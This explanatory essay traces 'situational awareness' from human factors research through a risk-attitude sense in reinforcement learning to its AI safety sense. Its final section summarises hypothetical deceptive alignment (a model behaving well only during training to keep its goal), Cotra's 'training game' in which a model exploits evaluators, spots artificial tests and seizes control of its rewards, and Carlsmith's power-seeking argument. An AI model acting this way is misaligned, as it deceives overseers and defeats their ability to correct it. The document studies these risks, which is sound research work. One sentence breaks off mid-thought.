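# Two meanings of "situational awareness" in AI: risk attitude in reinforcement learning and a model's knowledge of its own situation

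## What did "situational awareness" mean before AI researchers adopted it?

In a few related reinforcement learning papers, "situational awareness" means an agent's attitude to risk. This covers how much average reward the agent gives up to lower the chance of a very bad outcome or raise the chance of a very good one, and how that changes with the state of the task. In AI safety research, the phrase means a model's usable knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether people are training it, testing it or putting it to real use.

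"Situational awareness" comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. There it refers to an operator's understanding of what is in a changing environment, what it means and what will probably happen next. Researchers in that field have spent about forty years defining the idea, building tests for it and arguing about whether it explains anything.

### From the cockpit to a definition

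Pilots had the idea of situational awareness before psychologists did. In a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), Mica Endsley, the engineer whose account became the standard one, dates its recognition among military aircrews to the First World War. Her source is an unpublished 1986 manuscript subtitled "Let's get serious about the clue-bird", so the date may not be reliable. American fighter crews back from Korea and Vietnam reportedly used the phrase for the factor that decided dogfights. By 1983 the phrase had appeared in the technical literature, in a description of a prototype touch-screen navigation display.

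Automation then gave airlines their own reason to care about situational awareness. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* describes how crews who once had too much to do now had to oversee automated functions, which shifted the concern from overload to whether crews could still follow what the aircraft was doing.

The term became popular without an agreed definition. The Orlando volume's editors remarked that it "often seems to mean something different to almost everyone", and contributor Lloyd Hitchcock collected definitions that included a pilot's knowledge of his surroundings in light of his mission, a trainable skill, and a "sixth sense".

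Endsley's definition prevailed, which she published in 1987 and 1988 in a report for the aircraft maker Northrop and in conference papers. She built a full model around it in 1995 in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. She defined situation awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". These are three levels, and each depends on the one below it.

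Suppose a fighter pilot meets three enemy aircraft. At Level 1, perception, he notices the aircraft and their positions, speeds and headings. At Level 2, comprehension, he combines these facts to understand what they mean for his own goals. Three aircraft that close together, in that particular place, may be guarding the target he has come to bomb. At Level 3, projection, he predicts what they will do next. If one of them has gone on the offensive, he can anticipate how it is likely to attack, which gives him a little more time to choose a response. A novice may perceive as much as an expert but comprehend much less.

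The relevant "elements" differ from job to job. A driver needs to know the state of the car and the positions and movements of other vehicles, while a plant operator needs to know machine status and backlogs. Endsley therefore does not fix a list of elements, and limits awareness to the parts of the environment that matter to the task.

Much of the theory concerns how people manage all this in time, given limited attention and limited working memory, the small store in which they hold and combine what they have just noticed. Experts get round both limits with mental models, which are knowledge structures built up through long practice. Endsley borrows a formal description of these from John Holland and his co-authors. A categorisation function, P, maps objects in the world onto a smaller set of kinds in the model, so that a radar return with a certain speed and heading becomes "hostile fighter".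 A transition function, T′, takes the contents of the model from one moment to the next. The operator runs T′ forward to some later time, compares the result with what has happened by then, and refines P or T′ where the two disagree. Endsley uses "situation awareness" to mean the current state of such a model, filled in with the particulars of the moment. A known weakness is that an operator who has picked the wrong model will interpret new evidence in light of it, and may keep adjusting it long after he should have discarded it.

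### A state of knowledge or an activity?

Endsley uses the term only for a state of knowledge. She calls the scanning and interpreting that produce this knowledge "situation assessment", and she treats deciding what to do as a separate, later step.

Endsley's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. The crew had confusing identification signals and no correct information about the aircraft's changes in altitude, and they believed it was hostile. The expected response to a hostile aircraft was to warn it off, then fire if it ignored the warning. In Endsley's reading, the error was in the crew's situational awareness rather than their decision, so better training in decision-making would have done little good.

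A pilot can also understand his situation perfectly but lack the skill or time to act on it. Endsley found in a 1990 study that awareness was associated with performance only among participants who had the technical and operational ability to use what they knew. Participants who realised that their awareness was poor could sometimes adjust and avoid performing worse. In Gilson and colleagues' volume, she therefore claims only that good awareness makes good performance more probable.

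Kip Smith and Peter Hancock thought it was a mistake to divide knowledge from process. Their rival definition is the title of Smith and Hancock (1995), *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*. In an earlier version, presented at Orlando, they described awareness as part of a loop taken from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, in which the environment informs a person's knowledge, knowledge directs action, and action samples or alters the environment. They locate competence in the person's adaptation to the task, which stays constant as the loop repeats.

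"Externally-directed" rules out introspection. It also excludes idle watching, because in their view the goals and standards of performance must come from a "normative arbiter" in the task environment. Without one, they argue, awareness would always be perfect, since whatever a person happened to notice would count as the goal. They sketched a possible standard for air traffic control, in which each pair of aircraft is a point on a graph, with the distance between them on one axis and their relative velocity on the other. Safety thresholds divide the graph into three regions. A competent controller keeps every pair in the region where both aircraft may proceed. In the second region the controller must intervene, and in the third a collision is imminent and the pilots must take evasive action.

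Smith and Hancock's best evidence is that experienced controllers who are "losing the picture" often notice it. They conclude that awareness must include whatever builds and checks the picture, because a snapshot of knowledge can't explain the noticing. This is a fair point, but it is compatible with Endsley's account. She attaches a degree of confidence to the situation model, and a controller whose confidence is dropping is in much the condition that Smith and Hancock describe. Some of the disagreement is about what the word "awareness" should cover. The choice still has a practical consequence, because a continuing activity is harder to score than a state of knowledge. An experimenter can pause the task and compare what a controller knows with the facts.

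### Freezing the simulator

Endsley's method of measurement depends on pausing the simulation. She had found fault with all the alternatives. Pilots who rate their own awareness cannot know what they have missed, and in one missile trial their ratings after the flight closely tracked how well it had gone. Observers have to guess what a pilot believes from what he does. Eye trackers record where he looked, but not how he interpreted what he saw. Overall performance depends on workload, tactics and decision-making as well as awareness.

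In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The operator then answers a set of questions in random order, for instance by marking a particular aircraft's altitude on a scale. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record of that moment. The questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, and come from a prior analysis of what the job requires. Because nearly anything relevant may come up, operators cannot prepare by watching only one instrument.

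It was obvious from the start that people might not remember the situation once the screens had gone dark, and that the interruption might change how they flew. Endsley tested both possibilities at Northrop and published the results at Orlando and again in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995).

In the memory experiment, twelve former military fighter pilots flew simulated battles of two aircraft against four. If their answers relied on short-term memory, errors should have increased somewhere between 30 and 60 seconds after the freeze. Instead, accuracy showed no significant decline for as long as five or six minutes on any of the ten questions that Endsley could score. Of the other 16 questions, eleven had no suitable simulator record and five allowed only a subjective judgement. The ten scored questions covered things like heading, altitude and fuel, which are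 mostly matters of perception, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory for comprehension or projection.

In the other experiment, 25 pilots flew battles that were stopped up to three times, for between half a minute and two minutes each time. Neither kills nor losses differed significantly from those in thirty uninterrupted battles. Endsley was right to ask for more tests before anyone relied on this result, since an experiment with thirty battles in each condition could easily miss a small effect.

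### The circularity objection

A more basic complaint is that the concept explains nothing. John Flach, whose *Situation awareness* (1995) is the usual reference for this complaint, argued that the reasoning is circular. An investigator infers from a crew's wrong response that they had lost awareness, then uses the loss of awareness to explain the response. Richard Pew, speaking at Orlando, reported that Flach had already compared the idea to the emperor's new clothes, and suspected that researchers just wanted good performance. Later critics called the concept a folk model, so loose that no evidence could count against it.

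Defenders replied that measures of awareness predict performance, and that a prediction can fail. Against the strict form of the objection this seems to me_

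## How did the term come to mean risk attitude in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number that its designers attach to events in the task. One attempt at the task is an episode, the total reward from an episode is the return, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Most methods look for the policy with the highest average return. The average doesn't show how much returns vary, so even the best policy by this measure may carry a small chance of disaster.

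Risk attitude, the trade-off between average return and the spread of returns, has been studied for longer than most of reinforcement learning. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) cites work on it from control theory, operations research, finance and neuroscience, the earliest from 1972. By 2013, "risk-sensitive" was the established term.

"Situational awareness" came to mean risk attitude in 2016, in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* by Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor. They aimed to build risk into hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses among skills instead of single movements. A skill is a course of action that lasts several time steps, such as dribbling a ball towards goal. In their introduction, they describe skills with different risk attitudes, "also known as Situational Awareness", and cite two human factors sources for the phrase, one by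 Endsley and one by Smith and Hancock. They then say they will use "risk sensitivity", "risk attitude" and "SA" interchangeably. They give no argument for equating the terms, and they don't mention either source again.

### A team with ten minutes left

Mankowitz and colleagues' main example is a football match. A team one goal down with ten minutes left should take risks, such as long passes and shots from distance, while a team one goal up should keep the ball and run down the clock. Both teams want to be ahead at the final whistle, so they play differently only because of the score and the time left. Mankowitz and colleagues call adjusting risk in this way time-based situational awareness.

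They also describe a spatial kind. A self-driving car may be in a narrow lane or a wide one, on a wet road or a dry one, and its attitude to risk depends on how close it is to other vehicles and puddles. They illustrate this with a drawing, but all their experiments are on the time-based kind.

These definitions are loosely worded. In the introduction, situational awareness is the risk attitude. In the football example, it is what lets an agent adapt its behaviour to the time remaining, which sounds more like an ability to change its risk attitude. In the driving example, the distances determine the car's situational awareness "and therefore the risk attitude", as if situational awareness produced the risk attitude. The mathematics is clearer, because the only quantity in it that could be called situational awareness is an adjustable number that sets how boldly the agent performs a skill.

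### Enough reward instead of the most reward

The objective comes from earlier work by Huan Xu and Mannor on what they called probabilistic goal Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the field's standard description of a task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each move. Xu and Mannor's agent does not look for the highest average return. It looks for the policy that is most likely to reach a set total:

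maximise P(Σ rₜ ≥ β)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, the sum runs over every step up to a deadline T, and β is a threshold the designer picks in advance. It matters only whether the return is above or below β, not by how much.

Suppose an agent has one move left. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 3p. If p = 0.3, that average is 0.9, and an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the safe action. An agent that still needs 3 to reach a threshold chooses the risky action, because that gives it a 30% chance of success and the safe action gives it none.

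If p rises to 0.4, the risky action yields 1.2 on average, so the expected-reward agent takes it every time, however much it has already collected. A threshold agent that needs only 1 takes the safe action, because that is certain to succeed and the risky action would fail six times in ten.

The change in p did not affect the threshold agent's choices, which would be the same for any p between 0 and 1 because they depend only on how much more it needs to reach β. If it needs 1 or less, it plays safe. If it needs more than 1 but no more than 3, it gambles. If it has already reached β or needs more than 3, both actions are equally good. The same objective can therefore make the agent look cautious at one moment and reckless at the next.

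A technical obstacle is that standard algorithms choose an action based only on the current state. In a football simulation, the state might include the positions of the players and the ball but not the reward the agent has collected so far. Suppose the example has two rounds and β is 4. An agent that played safe in the first round has a total of 1 and must gamble in the second. An agent that gambled and won has a total of 3 and should now play safe. Both agents face the same two actions in the same round and differ only in their running totals.

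Mankowitz and colleagues, following Xu and Mannor, therefore add the running total of rewards to the state. The enlarged state is z = (x, w), where x is the original state and w is the total so far. Each original reward r now only changes w to w + r. At the deadline, the agent receives a single training reward of 1 if w ≥ β and 0 otherwise.

If a quantity is 1 on success and 0 on failure, its average is the probability of success. An agent that maximises expected reward in the altered task therefore maximises its chance of reaching β in the original task, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.

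The enlarged state does not include the time unless the designer adds it to x. This is odd in a method for time-based awareness, because an agent's best action generally depends on how many steps remain as well as on how much reward it still needs. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) also tracks the target in a closely related threshold problem, and its optimal policy has a separate decision rule for every time step. The state listed for the 2016 football experiment consists of positions on the field and the running total.

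### Skills with an adjustable setting

In the usual formulation, a skill has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy that chooses low-level actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. Mankowitz and colleagues add a fourth, a number y that they call the risk-awareness parameter. In their main experiment, y is how hard a footballer kicks the ball when dribbling.

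The agent picks a fresh value of y each time it uses the skill, so its choice has two tiers. One distribution, with parameters α, selects a skill σ given the enlarged state z. A second distribution, which belongs to that skill and has parameters Ω, then selects y given z. The probability of a particular skill at a particular setting is the product of the two:

μ(σ, y | z) = μ_α(σ | z) × μ_Ω(y | z)

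Because both tiers depend on z, the agent can learn to dribble hard in one part of the field and gently in another, or to change its setting as its total rises.

The agent learns α and Ω by policy gradient. After an episode, the algorithm computes the direction of parameter change that would make the agent's recent choices more probable, and scales the change by the episode's return. Averaged over many episodes, these changes point in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the calculation splits into one update for α and another for Ω.

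Because the reward is all-or-nothing, the agent can fail to learn if β is too high or too low. In the plain version of the algorithm, a failed episode has a return of 0 and does not change the parameters, so the agent learns nothing if it never reaches β. If β is so low that the agent always reaches it, the updates cancel out and the agent again learns nothing. The designer has to find a useful value between these extremes before training starts. Mankowitz and colleagues offer no procedure for this and list learning a threshold for each skill as future work.

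At update k, α has step size aₖ and Ω has a larger one, bₖ, so the risk settings can adapt to the current way of choosing skills before it changes much. Both step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that their sums are infinite (so the parameters can travel any distance) and quickly enough that the sums of their squares are finite (so the noise dies away).

Under these conditions, Mankowitz and colleagues prove that α and Ω converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal point, meaning one that no small change would improve. The proof assumes that for any fixed α the risk settings would always converge to one stable point, and that α would then do the same, which is hard to reconcile with a conclusion about a whole set of local optima. Mankowitz and colleagues do not check either assumption for football. Textbook versions of the argument also require the ratio aₖ/bₖ to shrink to zero,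 whereas the theorem requires only that bₖ be larger than aₖ.

Even if the assumptions hold, a locally optimal policy can be a poor one. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum chance of reaching β or a maximum training time. It also isn't specific to risk, because the same proof would work for any adjustable number attached to a skill, whatever its name.

### The football experiment

The experiment uses RoboCup 2D, a football simulator that is a common test for AI systems. One striker faces one goalkeeper for up to 150 time steps. The striker has three skills: move to the ball, dribble towards the goal, and shoot. Mankowitz and colleagues concentrate on one setting, dribbling power. They ran three independent trials of 20,000 training episodes each, and placed the striker in a match it was either losing 0–1 or winning 1–0. The threshold was 1.0 in both cases. For the losing case, they also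 trained an ordinary agent to maximise expected return. The results are averages over 100 evaluation episodes.

| | Threshold agent, losing | Threshold agent, winning | Expected-return agent, losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 74.3 ± 6.5 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 1.7 ± 1.2 |
| Episodes that ran out of time | 1.0 ± 1.7 | 90.3 ± 1.5 | 47.0 ± 3.6 |
| Episode length in steps | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 142.3 ± 1.5 | 107.3 ± 3.8 |
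| Balls captured by the keeper | 21 ± 5.3 | 7.3 ± 0.6 | no figure |
| Average reward | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 3.9 ± 1.1 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |

When losing, the striker dribbled at an average power of about 100 out of 150. It kicked hard near the halfway line and more softly as it approached the keeper, then shot. It scored in about three episodes out of four and lost the ball to the keeper in about one in five. When winning, it dribbled slowly up the field until its total passed the threshold, then stood on the ball until time ran out. Mankowitz and colleagues describe this as the human tactic of time-wasting and find it interesting that an agent can learn it just by maximising a risk-sensitive objective.

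The experiment is a fair demonstration of what a threshold can do, but the designers had already built much of the striker's behaviour into its rewards. The striker earned small amounts for moving to the ball, dribbling outside the penalty box and shooting from close range, and lost some for dribbling inside the box or shooting from far away. It also received a reward at every step for the state of the match, positive if it was winning and negative if it was losing or drawing. A winning striker can therefore pass 1.0 largely by letting time go by. A losing striker is penalised at every step, and the small rewards for dribbling don't make up the difference, so it has to score. Since β is the same in both cases, the two styles of play follow mainly from the sign of this per-step reward.

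The comparison with the ordinary agent, which was trained to maximise expected return, doesn't show that the task called for a different attitude to risk. Mankowitz and colleagues present it as a case of badly designed rewards, which the threshold agent overcomes and the ordinary agent does not. They say the ordinary agent settled for the small rewards and ended up standing on the ball. But its average reward was −0.3, against 6.3 for the threshold agent, so it did badly at maximising reward. An expected-return agent that had trained successfully would have scored goals too. The threshold seems to have helped training get unstuck, which is useful. Standing on the ball also doesn't account for all of the ordinary agent's failures, since about half of its episodes ended early without a goal.

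No expected-return agent played the winning case. That comparison would have best tested whether the threshold caused the time-wasting, because an agent that earns reward for every step it stays ahead has a reason to stall even without a threshold.

The striker apparently learned its settings separately for the losing and the winning match, so the experiment does not show one agent responding to a change in its situation, such as by going from bold to cautious after an equaliser.

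### From risk to vigour

Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor redefined the term a year later in *Situationally Aware Options* (2017), as the ability of an option (another standard word for a skill) to work in different scenarios by varying its behaviour according to an "awareness criterion". Risk is now one criterion among several. Their example is a share-trading strategy that becomes bolder or more careful with the state of the market and the results of the year so far. Another criterion is vigour, the force with which the agent acts, as when a self-driving car accelerates harder because its passenger is late for a meeting. A third is defence, as when an agent in danger shifts between fight and flight. They compare these changes in behaviour to the effect of dopamine on how forcefully or cautiously people act.

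They then concentrate on vigour. The method is the same as in 2016, but with terms renamed, so the risk-awareness parameter is now called the awareness parameter. The football results are also numerically identical. The losing striker that had played "risky football with aggressive dribbling" is now described as playing "aggressive, highly vigorous football". The bibliography no longer includes Endsley.

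Kicking a ball harder may well be both more vigorous and riskier, so neither description is wrong. But it is hard to see what "situational awareness" adds if its description can change from vigor to risk while the method and data stay the same. Both papers use a learned setting that changes how an agent carries out a skill, depending on the state of the task. That idea is broader than risk, and only the 2016 paper equates the phrase "situational awareness" with risk attitude.

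The 2017 paper includes one new experiment, the Bottomless Pit of Death. Two rooms lie on either side of a wall, with a pit above the wall and a wind that blows the agent eastwards at random speeds. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, -10 for falling into the pit, and -1 for every step or collision with the wall. Its options are crude because each uses fixed probabilities for moving north, south, east or west, regardless of the agent's position. An agent that starts close to the wall tends to get blown into the pit.

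Mankowitz and colleagues added an awareness parameter that could strengthen, weaken or slightly reverse the eastward move. After ten trials of 100,000 training episodes, the agent had learned to hold back on the left of the wall and push on towards the goal on the right. In evaluations of 1,000 episodes, it reached the goal 132 times on average, compared with 13 for an agent that used the original options and maximised expected return.

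This is a tenfold improvement, but the agent still falls short of the goal in most episodes. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the new agent has both a threshold objective and a position-dependent parameter that the old options lacked. An expected-return agent with the same parameter might have done just as well, but Mankowitz and colleagues did not test one.

They do reply to the more general objection that a designer could get the same behaviour from ordinary reinforcement learning by adjusting the rewards or adding time to the state. They answer that no general recipe exists for writing such a strategy into a reward function, and that expected return is known to be a poor model of attitudes to risk, citing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on human choices. They say that adding time is computationally inefficient and may still leave out something that matters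 to the next decision.

Some of this is persuasive, because in the one-step example no agent that maximises the expected value of the original payments will ever gamble at p = 0.3. But the threshold method works by changing the reward and enlarging the state, and the agent then maximises an expected value as usual. The football rewards were also designed by hand. As for efficiency, a clock adds only one number to the state, as does the running total that the method already uses.

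### Did anyone else use the term this way?

Almost nobody seems to have used "situational awareness" to mean an agent's risk attitude. Searches of the preprint literature turn up only the 2016 paper. A search can miss a passing use, but the later work closest to that paper consistently uses other terms for the same ideas. The 2016 paper also uses other technical terms, namely "risk-aware skill", "risk-awareness parameter" and "risk-aware distribution", and replacing "situational awareness" with "risk attitude" throughout would not change its meaning.

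*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) accounts for risk by training each of an agent's skills to maximise its expected return plus a bonus for "controllability", which is higher when the agent's predictions of value are more accurate. In one test, an agent crosses four rooms with some icy squares. An icy square gives a random reward between −15 and 15 and an ordinary square gives zero, so the average reward is the same and only the spread differs. The bonus leads the agent to avoid the ice. The designer sets a constant weight for the bonus, so the agent is equally cautious whether it is ahead or behind. Jain and colleagues call the general aim "risk-awareness".

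*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) later uses the threshold objective under the name "reliable" reinforcement learning, maximising the probability that the return exceeds a set level. Its example is a driver who wants the route most likely to arrive within a time limit, which may not be the route with the shortest average journey. It adds the amount still needed to the state, whereas Mankowitz and colleagues added the amount already collected. For a fixed threshold and undiscounted rewards, each amount can be calculated from the other.

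The largest body of related work concerns risk attitudes that change over time. Much of it belongs to distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. The agent can then rank actions by another feature of the distribution, often conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.1 it is the average of the worst tenth.

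Someone still has to choose α. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) make the risk level an input to the policy, so one trained robot can be more or less cautious without retraining. Their motivation is close to the spatial case of 2016, because a robot that is careful enough not to frighten pedestrians may be too careful to get through a narrow passage. They write that the right measure of risk "can vary with the environment and situation", and call their policies "risk-sensitive".

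Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent set α at every step. They start with a small grid world in which wind can turn the agent towards lava. They trained the agent in a light south wind, then tested values of α in steps of 0.1 under other winds. The best value was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a light north wind and 0.9 in a light east wind, so they conclude that no fixed value is sufficient. This evidence is weak. In the north wind, for instance, the failure rate ranged from 22% to 33%, and with 100 episodes per value, chance alone could easily produce differences that large.

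Their method uses two neural networks to estimate how familiar a state is. One has random, frozen weights, and the other learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The copying error u is small in familiar states and large in new ones. The agent sets α = e^(−u), so it bases its choices on the average of nearly all possible outcomes where it has plenty of experience, and on only the worst outcomes where it has little.

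Tests on simulated walking robots provide better evidence. On a course with varying obstacles, the adaptive agent eventually fell about a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and about a seventh as often as agents with a fixed level of caution. However, two of the fixed settings earned somewhat higher returns. A cautious agent also explores less, and on one simpler task some training runs stayed cautious and learned poorly.

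Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, refine the idea by separating uncertainty that comes from randomness in the task from uncertainty that comes from the agent not yet having learned enough about it. They estimate how much the agent has yet to learn from how much several networks disagree. For each state and action, they then choose the α that would have kept the resulting estimate of risk steadiest over the steps so far. To motivate the method, they show that in a pole-balancing task, an α that rose from 0.1 to 0.9 during training and then fell back beat every fixed value they tried.

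The footballer responds to the score, taking more risks when it is further from its target, while the adaptive agents in these two papers adjust their caution to what they have yet to learn. If an agent were losing a match in unfamiliar conditions, one approach could make it more cautious and the other less. But both approaches vary risk attitude with the agent's circumstances, which is what the 2016 paper called situational awareness. Schubert and colleagues write of adapting risk sensitivity to "the agent's current situation", and Wu and colleagues complain that rival methods are "not situation-dependent". Neither group calls this situational awareness, writing instead of risk-aware agents and levels of risk-awareness.

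Recent theoretical work still uses the same vocabulary. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) deals with agents that learn indefinitely and whose attitude to risk may change over time. It formally defines a "risk-aware observation" as an observation paired with the agent's current risk attitude. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but may be damaged beyond repair if it tries to enter the third. They call a robot that stays out "risk-averse" and one that tries to enter "risk-seeking".

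## How did the term come to mean a model's knowledge of its own situation?

AI safety researchers worried about models that understand their own training before they had a name for that understanding. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* without using the phrase "situational awareness". Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the network scores well on an objective its developers chose. Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens if the resulting network itself searches for ways to reach a goal that isn't quite the one the developers chose. Such a network might score well just so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue that goal once nothing can change it. They called this deceptive alignment.

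Their toy example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. The developers want it to go to corner A, but it has acquired the goal of reaching corner B in as many runs as possible. The first two of its five runs are training, and if it makes a wrong move in either, the training algorithm replaces its goal with the developers' goal. The last three runs stand for deployment, when nothing modifies the robot. If it heads for B in the first run, it gets there only once, because its goal is then replaced and it goes to A every time. By going to A in both training runs, it keeps its old goal and can then reach B three times.

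The trick works only because Hubinger and colleagues assume that the robot knows what the developers reward, what happens to robots that disappoint them, and when training stops. This knowledge makes up much of what later writers called situational awareness.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The system need not know that a training algorithm exists, only that there is pressure on it to behave in a certain way.

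Hubinger and colleagues describe two main ways a model could learn about its own situation. Information about the training objective improves its score, so training may build that information in bit by bit. The model could also work out its situation from the data it handles. A system that forecasts technology shares, for instance, may need to read about current AI, and some of what it reads may apply to itself. Once the model has a reason to deceive, it also has a reason to look for even slight differences between training and deployment. But they point out that a deceptive model uses computation to watch for the right moment to defect, which an honest one could spend on its task, though they suspect the extra computation may be small.

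### Carlsmith's strategic awareness

Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), uses a similar-sounding term, "strategic awareness", for something else. It is one of three properties he requires of the systems he discusses, which might try to gain power over people. A planning system has it if the models of the world it plans with can represent fairly accurately "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of power".

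As a rough test, such a system could answer questions about what would happen if it gained more computing power or resisted people who wanted to switch it off. It would answer about as well as a person and use the same understanding in its planning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, doesn't qualify because it models only the game. A language model that could answer the questions but made no plans wouldn't qualify either.

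Carlsmith's strategic awareness overlaps with knowledge of one's own situation, since a system that reasons about what would happen if people turned it off must have some representation of itself. But his definition doesn't require the system to know how it was made or whether it is currently in training. A model could also recognise a safety test without representing anything about power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument in a table, which places strategic awareness opposite a claim labelled "situational awareness", that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are still in training or already in real use. These are different premises, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

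### Playing the training game

The term entered this literature through *Without specific countermeasures*, a July 2022 post by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex learns many kinds of tasks by reinforcement learning, and much of its reward comes from human judgements of its work. Cotra makes three simplifying assumptions: Magma builds the most powerful model it can, this way of training is enough to produce one, and the company takes only basic and obvious precautions. She argues that if all three hold, AI systems are more likely than not to take control from humanity, but she doesn't claim that the first and third are true.

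Cotra introduces situational awareness as "a cluster of skills". These include referring to yourself and making predictions about yourself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped you and still affect you, and knowing where you stand relative to others who may have power over you and how your actions affect them.

Cotra treats situational awareness as a matter of degree. Computer-controlled characters in a video game are at the bottom, with no sign of awareness of a world outside the game. With a suitable prompt, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could output that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it couldn't consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training, so Cotra judged that it had little situational awareness. Laboratory mice may have a steadier sense of themselves, but no notion of what an experiment is.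 Dogs can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren make subtler inferences about their teachers. Cotra expects Alex to be well beyond the children, closer to a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect the grading.

Alex could learn about its situation without any sudden insight. It works with people all day, and their feedback gives it many clues about what they look for and what they overlook. Magma would probably teach it directly that it is a machine learning model, because an assistant that knows its role is more useful. To do AI research, which is among the most profitable work Magma could give it, Alex would also have to understand how engineers train models. Cotra thinks "I am a machine learning model" would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall.

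This knowledge matters to her argument because the people who judge Alex make mistakes. If they hold a false belief, a true answer gets less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet about it. A model with little understanding of its training might find a few such cases by chance, but one that understands its training well can predict them and do what gets rewarded even when its trainers intended something else. Training reinforces whatever gets rewarded, so it favours a model that does this over an honest one. Cotra calls this behaviour "playing the training game".

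The same knowledge makes the usual fixes less reliable. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, the model has an incentive to learn their weaknesses instead. If Magma writes artificial scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving, and punishes it when it does, the model has an incentive to judge how likely each scenario is to be artificial. In both cases, its behaviour improves wherever Magma can check. Cotra argues that Magma would see this improvement whether the model had become honest or had become better at playing the training game.

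In the story, the difference shows only after deployment. Many copies of Alex speed up research until people can no longer follow the details, and eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. Cotra argues that an Alex with some other ambition would reach a similar conclusion, since human control would interfere with that ambition. Punishing a failed attempt might just teach it to wait for a better chance.

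A footnote describes the training game as closely related to deceptive alignment. They differ slightly, because a model whose only goal is reward can play the training game, while the deceptively aligned robot on the grid treats reward as a means to another goal. Both would need to know about their training to succeed.

Some people Cotra talked to objected that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy for training to find, so models would settle on it even if deception earned slightly more reward. She replies that it would be "dangerous and brittle" to bet that training is powerful enough to produce a transformative model yet weak in just the way that suits us. This is a good reason not to rely on luck, but a weaker reason to expect the bad outcome, because the strategy that earns the most reward isn't necessarily the one training will find. Cotra acknowledges in another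 footnote that this is a further question, and says she believes training would find the highest-reward strategy. The claim that capable models will understand their situation is better supported than the claim about what they will do with that understanding, since developers have commercial reasons to give it to them.

### Ngo's spectrum

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) aim to connect arguments like Cotra's to published research on neural networks. They credit her with the term, and in the revised version of their paper they narrow it to a single skill, which they also call "self-reasoning". A model has this skill if it can identify which of its abstract knowledge is relevant to itself and to the context it is running in, and apply that knowledge when choosing what to do.

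They give examples of what a model high on the spectrum would know and be able to use. It would know how people will respond to its behaviour, and especially what its supervisors hope to see. It would know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, which algorithms and data its developers probably used, what interface it is working through, and how people might deploy other copies of it.

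Ngo and colleagues add that behavioural tests can detect situational awareness, and that it "should not be confused with notions of awareness in philosophy or psychology". They don't mention consciousness, but the remark rules out reading the term as a claim about inner experience. Taken literally, it also rules out the human factors sense, which is a notion of awareness from psychology, though nothing suggests that they had Endsley in mind.

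In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues asked language models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. Ngo and colleagues put the same questions to a March 2023 version of GPT-4, without worked examples, and it answered 85% correctly. They also showed GPT-4 news articles and asked whether each could have been part of its training data, and it classified all of them correctly. With the explicit dates removed, it could still use indirect clues, such as a person having a different job than in the training data.

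Neither result shows much situational awareness. A model can answer questions about its architecture by recalling what people have written about similar models. Noticing that an article is too recent is much easier than telling a realistic test from real use. Ngo and colleagues have a similar reservation about the second experiment, which covers only data from the first stage of training. They are also more interested in models that use such information without prompting, whereas in both experiments the question directs the model's attention to its own training.

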